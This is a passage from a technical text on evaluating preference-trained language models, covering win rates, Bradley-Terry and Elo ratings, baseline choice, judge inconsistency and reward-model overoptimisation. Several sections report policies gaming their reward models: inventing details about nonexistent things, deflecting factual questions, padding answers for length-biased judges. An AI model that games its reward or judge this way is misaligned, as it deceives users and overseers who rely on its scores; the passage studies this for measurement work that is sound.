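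An evaluator can reasonably reject prevalence-consistency, because an average can hide a few terrible answers, as the mean reward did for policy R in the earlier table. A developer is right to require that no more than one answer in a thousand be dangerous, though the theorem excludes this rule. The condition also rules out giving credit for variety, because a policy that alternates between two equally good styles must score the same as one that always uses one of them.

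Zhang and Ranganath restrict their claim to evaluations based on preference data alone. In that setting, the result gives evaluators a reason to sample fresh responses from the policy and average the verdicts. It does not help them choose the prompts, the baseline, the judge or h.

### When mean reward and win rate disagree

One choice of h turns the win rate into mean reward. The logit, h(P) = log[P/(1 − P)], converts a probability into log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the log-odds that the judge prefers y to y₀ are r(x, y) − r(x, y₀), so

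E[logit P] = E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y₀)]

The right-hand side is the policy's mean reward minus the baseline's. If the prompts and baseline are fixed, the baseline's mean reward is constant, so the policy's mean reward is a logit win rate plus that constant.

The equation holds for every policy and baseline only if Bradley-Terry holds, because it becomes the Bradley-Terry formula when each always gives one response. That formula is demanding because it requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778 (odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5).

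Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two causes: cycles in people's preferences and differences between annotators. Such differences can cause a misfit even if no annotator is inconsistent. Suppose half the annotators rate A 2 units of reward above B and B 2 units above C, while the other half choose at random. A then beats B 69 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 83 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 74 per cent. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from this problem and examines which patterns of preference a Bradley-Terry model can represent.

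Mean reward and the ordinary win rate can point in opposite directions even if the formula holds exactly. Suppose preference training raises the reward by 0.5 on 90 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 6 on the other 10 per cent. The mean change is

0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.15

The win rate against the old model is

0.9 × sigmoid(0.5) + 0.1 × sigmoid(−6) = 0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.56

The average reward fell, yet people would prefer the new model's response 56 per cent of the time. If the evaluator instead counts a win for each prompt on which the reward rose, the new model's win rate is 90 per cent.

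The mean score change and the win rate disagree because the sigmoid flattens at large score differences. A response that is 3 units worse loses 95 per cent of comparisons, so making it another 3 units worse barely lowers the win rate. If responses to the bad prompts were 3 units worse instead of 6, the mean change would rise from −0.15 to +0.15, but the win rate would rise only from 56.0 to 56.5 per cent.

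The win rate estimates how often a user who saw both responses would choose the new one. The falling mean suggests that some responses got much worse, and the next step is to read them. They may all be refusals of ordinary medical questions, which a developer would want to fix before release, or they may share a harmless feature that the reward model scores badly. The sizes of large losses call for particular caution, because a drop of 6 corresponds to a 0.25 per cent chance of winning, which a developer could check only with thousands of human votes on similar pairs.

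Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under Bradley-Terry, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response gets the best possible score for every h and against every baseline. Changing h can therefore only change how other policies rank against each other, but these include every policy a developer is likely to train. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets to maximise P, log P or logit P, none of these choices of h reliably gave the highest win rate. Optimisation success predicted win rate better than the choice of h did, so they suggest training with several seeds.

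### What the baseline does to the result

A policy's win rate against one baseline is a weak predictor of its win rate against another. AlpacaEval once used Davinci003 as its baseline and later switched to GPT-4 Turbo, and a policy could easily score 90 per cent against the older model and 40 per cent against the newer one.

A weak baseline also makes good policies harder to tell apart. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, every prompt has the same reward gaps, and two policies score 3.0 and 3.5 reward units above a weak baseline. Their win rates against it are 95.3 and 97.1 per cent, less than two points apart. In a direct comparison, the stronger policy beats the weaker one 62 per cent of the time. Sampling noise also shrinks as win rates approach 100 per cent, but it shrinks less than the gap between the policies does. A very strong baseline causes the same problem, because all the policies lose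 to it almost every time.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how the choice of baseline affects rankings by using each of 22 models in turn as the baseline. Five open-weight judges each compared every pair of models on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult questions and creative writing tasks, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. This let them check how closely the ranking from each baseline matched the ranking from all pairs.

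With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. The ranking based on comparisons with it had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, with only 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818, or 21 pairs in the wrong order. The weakest models were also poor baselines. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with it on those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

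The researchers also define a baseline's informativeness as the share of cases, over all prompts and pairs of models, in which the two models get different verdicts against it. It was 45 per cent for o3 and 61 per cent for o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 baselines. Even with a good baseline, many comparisons don't separate the two models, because a win-or-lose verdict does so only if one model beats the baseline and the other loses to it. The judges in this study also said whether each win was slight or clear, which separated some more pairs.

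The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Kendall correlations between the all-pairs rankings and Chatbot Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.33 for the worst judge to 0.51 for the best, a difference of 0.18. For a single judge, switching from the worst baseline to the best changed the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31. These correlations are all low, so a good baseline mostly helps an evaluator recover the judge's own ranking without comparing every pair of models, and people may not agree with that ranking.

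For preference training, the SFT model is usually the natural baseline, because the developer wants to know whether the training helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline wherever one exists, but advise against using the results to compare the other models with each other. A developer with two candidate policies should therefore compare them directly. With up to three models, comparing every pair takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an outside baseline. A developer ranking more models needs a baseline that performs near the middle of the group. The researchers needed only ten prompts to identify the least informative baselines.

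### Cycles

Ranking policies by their win rates against one baseline assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If the judge's preferences instead form a cycle, where C beats A, the ranking depends on which model is the baseline.

Xu and colleagues looked for non-transitive verdicts on the AlpacaEval prompts. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the responses of three models at a time, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0 per cent of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5 per cent when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21 and 23 per cent in every case.

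Most of those violations involved ties. The team treated any preference probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted it as a violation if, say, A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. A judge that cannot detect small differences will often produce such violations without seriously contradicting itself. When the team removed the tie band, leaving almost only true cycles, the rates fell to 0.2–2.9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2–2.0 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles on 25 per cent of prompts.

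Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo's figure is low because fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, keep its verdicts in a consistent order. A judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle, so the low figure is not evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo judges well.

Many violations of transitivity seem to come from unreliable verdicts. For three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 68 prompts, and on 67 of those at least one verdict depended on which response came first. Prompting the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less dependent on order, but raised the number of prompts with a cycle from 23 to 47. When the judge could also declare ties, the number of violations rose to 92, though some of these involved ties.

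Later judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports three-way cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. These figures show that a newer judge is not necessarily more consistent, but they are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues because the questions and the method of counting differ.

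Some cycles reflect real preferences. Suppose three models answer equal numbers of coding, writing and advice prompts, and a perfectly consistent judge ranks them as follows:

| Prompt type | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Advice | C | A | B |

Suppose three models are compared on equal numbers of coding, writing and advice prompts. A beats B on coding and advice, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and advice. Each model therefore beats the next two-thirds of the time, forming a cycle even though no single verdict is inconsistent. The same can happen within one prompt if the judge weighs several criteria. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes using cycles to find and filter out unreliable judgements, but acknowledges that this would discard valid preferences when a cycle reflects real preferences.

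Cycles between whole models seem to be rare. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they showed the judge each pair twice in each order. When they called the judge only once, with the pair in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Smaller inconsistencies are more common, and they can still change a ranking. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50 per cent of the time against the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. The researchers ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once, and only a fifth of the models kept the same position in every ranking. This is a strict test, because a model that moves up shifts every model it passes, and sampling noise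 would cause some changes even if preferences were perfectly transitive.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

To rank many models without relying on one baseline, evaluators can compare many pairs and fit a single rating R to each model. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the predicted win rate of model i against model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

A gap of 100 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of about 64 per cent for the higher-rated model, 200 points to 76 per cent and 400 points to 91 per cent. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of Bradley-Terry strength equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. As with reward scores, only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

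A Bradley-Terry fit chooses the ratings that make the whole set of recorded results most probable. Suppose X beats Y on 60 per cent of prompts, Y beats Z on 70 per cent and X beats Z on 70 per cent, with equal numbers of comparisons. No three ratings can reproduce these results, because the first two imply 77.8 per cent for the third. With Z's rating set at 0, the best fit gives Y about 123 and X about 172. These ratings predict win rates of 57, 67 and 73 per cent, each 3 points away from the recorded figure.

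The fit always returns a ranking or a tie, even if the data form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 60 per cent win rate, all three models get the same rating and the predicted win rate for every pair is 50 per cent. A reader who sees only the ratings would conclude that the models are evenly matched. Publishing the table of pairwise win rates alongside the ratings makes such cases visible.

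An evaluator can also update Elo ratings after every comparison by adding K × (result − predicted result) to each model's rating, where K is a constant that sets the step size. The final ratings then depend on the order of the comparisons. If two equally rated models each win once and K is 32, the model that won the second comparison finishes about 3 points ahead. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that both this order and the value of K can affect the ratings of language models. Updating makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change between comparisons, so fitting the ratings once to all the results is better.

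Ratings based on comparisons between all pairs of models match human rankings somewhat better than win rates against one baseline do. For the 20 models that Xu and colleagues studied, the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking ordered 17 of the 190 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena. Length-controlled ratings fitted to all the pairs reduced this to 13. Because comparing every pair requires many evaluations, Xu and colleagues also tested a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. With 20 models, each new model needs only about five opponents, and the results were nearly as good as those from comparing every pair.

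Here too, an evaluator needs a rule for ties, and can count each one as half a win, drop it, or use an extended model such as Rao-Kupper or Davidson, which also predicts how often ties occur. In both extensions, ties are most likely between evenly matched models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* presents evidence that fits poorly with this assumption, since it suggests that ties depend more on the question than on how evenly matched the models are.

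Rating each model with one number also assumes that its strength is the same against every opponent and on every kind of prompt. If a model is excellent at code and poor at writing, its rating depends on the mix of prompts. Two leaderboards with different prompts, voters or tie rules can therefore both be correct and still show different gaps between the same two models.

Bai and colleagues multiply reward differences by 174 to get Elo differences, and describe reward scores, Elo scores and win rates as conceptually interchangeable. They are interchangeable for a single pair of responses under Bradley-Terry, but may not be for averages over many prompts. In the earlier example, the mean reward fell by 0.15, which converts to a loss of 26 Elo points, while the win rate of 56 per cent converts to a gain of 42.

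## Why the reward used in training cannot judge the result

Mean reward and win rate can disagree even when a reward model describes people's preferences exactly. Judging a policy with the same reward model used to train it is a bigger problem, because any training that works raises that score, whether or not the responses get better. A win rate computed from the same scores has the same defect.

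The argument for trusting the training reward rests on three premises:

1. The reward model agrees with people on test pairs it did not see in training.
2. The tuned policy's responses resemble the responses in those pairs.
3. The reward model's errors are unrelated to what training selects.

If all three conditions held, a policy with a higher reward would be a better policy. Developers can check agreement on test pairs before they train the policy, and training won't change that result because the pairs and the reward model stay the same. But training changes the policy's responses, so they stop resembling the test pairs. It also selects responses by the reward model's score, so it favors responses that the model wrongly scores too high.

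### The policy's responses stop resembling the test pairs

The pairs used to fit a reward model often come from the SFT model. Suppose that, in those pairs, replies to anxious users contain up to two comforting sentences, and labelers usually prefer the reply with more. A reward model can fit these choices well by raising the score slightly for each comforting sentence. A policy trained on it may then answer a user panicking about a presentation with fifteen comforting sentences and no advice. The pairs included no such reply, so the reward model was not trained to score it low.

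Bai and colleagues saw something similar early in their project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Better responses were also harder to judge. A later reward model picked the response people preferred in 74 per cent of test pairs from the initial models, 70 per cent from best-of-n sampling and 67 per cent from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

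More preference data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the SFT model's responses generally differs from the one that best fits the tuned policy's responses. The paper's method refits the reward model on the existing pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce than the SFT model. For example, a pair gets a weight of nine if the policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to produce each of its responses. The method needs no new labels and produced better policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, which suggests that the change in responses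 causes at least part of the problem.

### Training selects the reward model's errors

Even if the responses stayed within familiar territory, the errors would not be harmless. Write the reward as r = g + e, where g is the true quality of a response and e is the reward model's error. A small step of reinforcement learning changes the average of any property f of the responses by about

η × Cov(f, r)

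where η is the size of the step and the covariance runs over the policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose that e is unrelated to g. Then Cov(g, r) = Var(g) and Cov(e, r) = Var(e), so average quality and average error both rise. The share of the reward gain that reflects real quality is

Var(g) / [Var(g) + Var(e)]

Errors that are unrelated to quality are still related to the score, because the score includes them. If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 per cent of the gain in score comes from higher quality and 20 per cent from error.

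Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance rule directly in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They altered a reward model to score headings, list markers and other features higher or lower, and computed the covariances before training any policy on the altered versions. These forecasts had the correct direction for all 20 changes whose predicted sign was consistent across starting policies, and explained 82 per cent of the standardised change after 200 steps. The rule was less dependable for the gap between the training reward and a gold reward. It ranked the altered reward models almost perfectly by their effect on that gap over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed.

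### Best-of-n with a random scorer

Best-of-n makes the circularity easy to prove. Suppose it has selected one of n responses to a prompt. An evaluator then draws one more response from the same model and uses the same scorer to compare the two. All n + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so if no scores tie, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra response has it with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the selected response wins, so its win rate is

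n / (n + 1)

When the scorer that picks the best of 16 responses also judges the result, best-of-16 beats ordinary sampling 16/17 of the time, or 94 per cent. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so this holds even for a scorer that gives each response a random number. Any other judge would put that random scorer's win rate at 50 per cent, because picking the response with the highest random number is the same as picking one at random.

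Real reward models fall between random and perfect. The table shows the win rate of best-of-16 for scorers of different quality, assuming scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution.

| Correlation between score and true quality | Win rate by the selecting scorer | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 94% | about 70% |
| 0.7 | 94% | about 83% |
| 1 | 94% | 94% |

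A developer who reports only the middle column has reported the value of n.

A similar result holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The SFT model has no divergence from itself, so its penalised reward is just its average reward. Any policy whose penalised reward is at least as high must satisfy

(policy's average reward) − (SFT model's average reward) ≥ β × KL

The right-hand side is never negative, so the reward cannot fall, whatever r measures. A higher training reward is therefore evidence that the optimiser worked.

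DPO uses β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as an implicit reward. Its average over the policy's own responses equals β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model π_ref. Scoring a DPO policy this way therefore measures how far it has moved from the reference model, not whether it has improved.

Best-of-n also moves the distribution of responses, by at most

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats, and for n = 256 it is about 4.5 nats. The formula comes from ranking the model's possible responses by score. If u is the share that scores below a given response, best-of-n makes that response more likely by a factor of n u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if the score is a fixed function of the response and ties never occur. Otherwise it is only a bound. With the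 random scorer, for example, the selected responses have the same distribution as ordinary samples, so the true KL divergence is zero.

### Measuring overoptimisation

These proofs show that the training reward can rise without any improvement in true quality. Two experiments from 2022 measured how true quality changes as the reward rises.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model compared pairs of responses and labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The team generated 100,000 such comparisons and used them to train smaller proxy models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

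The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold reward R with

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale because, for small changes to a policy, the divergence is proportional to the square of the change. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 4 nats, where n is about 150. At 9 nats, where n is about 22,000, the gold reward has fallen to 0.75.

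Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Independent, normally distributed errors alone would only slow its rise as the proxy reward increased. Larger proxies delayed the fall, and training on more comparisons also helped, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments gave no explicit law for the effect of dataset size.

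The gold model is also a limitation because it shared an architecture with the proxies, so they may all miss the same flaws that human judges would notice. People can be misled by a response that only looks good, and an experiment without people cannot detect that.

Bai and colleagues used human comparisons and no gold model. They split their data in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and also scored them with the other. The two scores were similar early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training gave the higher average. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

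This design needs no new labels, but it can miss errors that the two reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same labelers and the same language models, so the reward models may have learned the same mistakes, in which case their scores would rise together. The team therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of its policies from different points in training. The policies improved substantially, but their Elo scores from these comparisons did not match the reward model's predictions.

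### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is subject to overoptimisation even though it never queries a reward model during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

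Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Loosely constrained runs often reached their best result after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the alternative losses. Penalising length did not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

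For DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate, and the training loss predicted the win rate no better. This supports Zhang and Ranganath's advice to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate.

### Errors among the best responses matter most

Reward models with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of damage, depending on where their errors fall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse this for a policy that reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. They rank the reference model's responses by gold reward and place them evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy reward uses the same set of values but may assign them to the wrong responses. The win rate against the reference model is then

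W = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true rank of the response that the proxy places at u. The KL divergence depends only on β, so errors change the win rate without changing the distance the policy moves.

The factor e^(u/β) gives high-scoring responses most of the weight. With β = 0.2, the top tenth carries about 40 per cent of it and the bottom half less than 8 per cent. Consider two faulty proxies. One reverses the order of the worst half of responses, and the other reverses the order of the best half. Each ranks 75 per cent of random pairs correctly, but they produce very different policies:

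| β | KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 nats | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 nats | 98% | 98% | 52% |

When the proxy reward ranks the best half of responses in reverse order, the win rate starts at 50 per cent, rises past 60 and falls back toward 50 as training pushes harder. The proxy's errors stay the same throughout, but weak optimisation mostly benefits from the proxy's ability to tell good responses from bad ones, while strong optimisation concentrates on the responses it orders wrongly. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues find that a policy trained on a proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly approaches the best possible win rate at moderate KL.

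The theoretical model assumes, for simplicity, that responses of equal quality get equal scores and that the policy can reach the exact optimum. But it explains why a reward model's accuracy on ordinary SFT pairs is poor evidence about a heavily optimised policy, since few of those pairs contain two excellent responses.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined them by comparing pairs of sample answers. On health prompts, the trained model's win rate against a stronger Qwen model was 22.4 per cent when refinement used one pair of good answers, 26.5 per cent with one pair of better answers and 34.4 per cent with four varied pairs of better answers. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so part of the gain could reflect its own preferences.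 But scores on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.291 to 0.351 over the same conditions, which makes it less likely that those preferences explain the whole gain.

### Two equally accurate reward models

Wang, Du and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). They built policies and reward models from small open models in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They trained all the reward models on one pool of comparisons, to which each family's SFT model had contributed equally. With equal data, the Qwen reward model was more accurate than the others, so for the main experiment they trained it on only 3,000 pairs. The Qwen and Llama reward models used for reinforcement learning then both had 79.8 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs.

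The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, which made it less likely to be biased towards one family. The team also used judges from unrelated families. Two Gemma 4 models agreed with the gold reward on 85 and 86 per cent of calibration pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87 per cent of the pairs it decided. Haiku's verdicts were inconsistent more often when the order of the answers was swapped, and counting those cases as half agreement lowers its figure to about 79 per cent.

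With both rewards on a common scale, Wang and colleagues measure the unsupported share of a gain:

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

The share of the proxy reward's gain that gold reward did not match is 0 per cent if both rose equally, and above 100 per cent if gold reward fell. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41 and 66 per cent. In one run, it was 7 per cent at step 50 and 39 per cent at the end. Gold reward in that run stopped improving around step 370, while the proxy continued to rise.

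The policies did improve. The Gemma judges gave the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model a win rate of about 67 per cent against its own SFT model. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, falling by at most 0.10 standard deviations. The team credits the KL penalty, and gold reward did fall further in a run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones. A developer who watched only the proxy would have correctly concluded that the policies improved, but would have overestimated the gain by a factor of roughly two or more.

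The team tested what the policies had learned by asking them 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". A Gemma model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Unsupported share | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual question unanswered | Answers factual question correctly |
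|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen SFT | none | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama SFT | none | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained on the Qwen reward model answered almost everything and invented what they did not know, while those trained on the Llama reward model typically explained how to look up the answer without giving it. The Llama policy had a low rate of invention, but it also answered only 2 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly. An evaluator who tested only for invention might have mistaken its behaviour for honesty.

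The two reward models had identical accuracy, and neither could verify facts. The Qwen model scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty, while the Llama model came to score deflection higher. After training, the policies were still about as likely as their SFT models to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested, because neither reward model scored such answers higher. Training seems to have amplified errors that raised the score and left unchanged those that neither raised nor lowered it, as the covariance rule would predict.

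More preference data reduced the unsupported share. With best-of-64, the share averaged 42 per cent for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25 per cent for 20,000 and 17 per cent for 80,000. Best-of-n did not optimize enough to lower gold reward in these tests, even at n = 256.

Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same pretrained family mattered much less. Relative to the gold reward, reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other reward models did. This bias was present before any selection, and neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning clearly increased it. A fixed bias mostly cancels out when a developer compares a policy with its own SFT model, but it can change the result of a close comparison between a Qwen policy and a Llama policy.

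All the policies and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and used English prompts, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. The gold reward also supplied the labels used to train the proxies, so those labels lacked the noise and disagreement found in human data. A developer using human labels could therefore face a larger gap than the one measured here.

### Comparing methods at equal KL

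Suppose training method A reaches a human win rate of 60 per cent and method B reaches 64 per cent. If A moved the policy 10 nats of KL divergence from its starting point and B moved it 40, B may only have trained for longer, and A might match or beat it at the same divergence. Comparing final checkpoints therefore mixes the quality of a method with the choice of when to stop training.

In Gao and colleagues' setup, changing the strength of the KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. Runs with different penalties differed after the same number of steps, but their gold rewards lay on one curve when plotted against KL divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy reward used in training at a given KL, so an evaluator with only that reward would have seen an improvement that the gold reward didn't confirm. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

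The results of Wang and colleagues also change when the policies are compared at equal KL. After 600 steps, the Llama policies had moved 179 and 261 nats from their SFT models, and the Qwen policies had moved 112 and 119. The Llama policy trained on the Llama reward model had the largest unsupported share, at 66 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model. When both policies were 4 nats from their SFT models, the shares were 17 and 14 per cent, a difference well within the uncertainty.

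Equal KL does not mean equal optimisation pressure, especially across algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. A policy can also increase its KL through changes that don't affect quality, such as swapping one greeting for another. Matching KL therefore shows only how much quality each method delivers for a given departure from the reference model. It is useful to plot gold reward against proxy reward as well. On that plot, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

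A fair comparison plots win rate, as judged by humans or another independent evaluator, against KL from the reference model for several checkpoints of each method. All the measurements need the same reference model, prompts and sampling settings. The KL of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so per-token KL is not a substitute when response lengths differ. If the curves cross, no method is best at every KL, and the developer has to say which KL values matter.

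### Uses of the training reward

Developers can still use the training reward to monitor and debug a run. A flat reward curve may come from a learning rate that is too low, a reward with the wrong sign or a bug that cuts off responses before scoring. A sudden jump is a reason to read the latest outputs, since the policy may have learned an easy way to raise its score.

Locating a reward model's errors also helps. Wang and colleagues searched for pairs of responses to the same prompt with nearly equal gold reward but very different proxy reward. A judge model described the differences in 228 such pairs. The responses with inflated proxy scores more often had structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers. A developer can run the same search with a modest number of human ratings in place of the gold reward.

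To track quality during training, developers can score a sample of outputs with a separate reward model that isn't used in training. The design used by Bai and colleagues requires the fewest resources. A reward model with a different base model and different preference data is a stronger check, because it is less likely to share the training reward model's errors. If the separate model's score stalls while the training reward climbs, the developer has reason to stop and collect human judgements.

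Even an independent score becomes biased once developers use it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose sixteen checkpoints are equally good, and each measured win rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest measured win rate will overstate the true one by about 3.5 points on average, just as best-of-16 sampling inflates a score. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its win rate on another, preferably with a different judge.

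## Length and formatting: bias or preference?

Reporting a checkpoint's win rate with a different judge helps only if the two judges make different errors, and many automatic judges favour long answers. Preference-tuned policies also tend to write longer answers than their SFT models. A critic who says that length has inflated a win rate may be making any of these claims:

1. People prefer longer answers.
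2. The judge prefers longer answers more than people do.
3. Training exploits the difference between the judge and people.

Human votes can show that people prefer length itself only if the paired answers differ in little besides length, since a longer answer usually contains more. A judge has a length bias if it picks the longer response more often than people do on the same pairs. If people pick it 58 per cent of the time and the judge 68 per cent, the bias is 10 points, which the judge's rate alone would not show. To show that a model has learned to exploit this bias, evaluators have to compare it before and after training and find that its responses got longer and its judged win rate rose by more than its human one.

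Suppose a user asks how to bleed a radiator, and the SFT model explains how to open the valve with a key and close it when water appears. Policy X gives the same answer but adds that the user should first turn off the heating and let the radiator cool. Policy Y also starts with the SFT model's answer, then repeats it in different words. Both additions are 40 tokens long. People prefer X's answer to the SFT model's, and a judge that agrees with them is not biased. If people see no improvement in Y's answer but the judge prefers it to the SFT model's, the judge has a length bias, and training that teaches the policy to pad its answers exploits that bias.

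### A reward for length alone

The best-known evidence of exploitation comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (synthetic assistant dialogues). They sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket, where a gain cannot come from a large change in length.

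They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length of between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each policy with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | Mean tokens, SFT → PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal PPO | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of 8 SFT responses |
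|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

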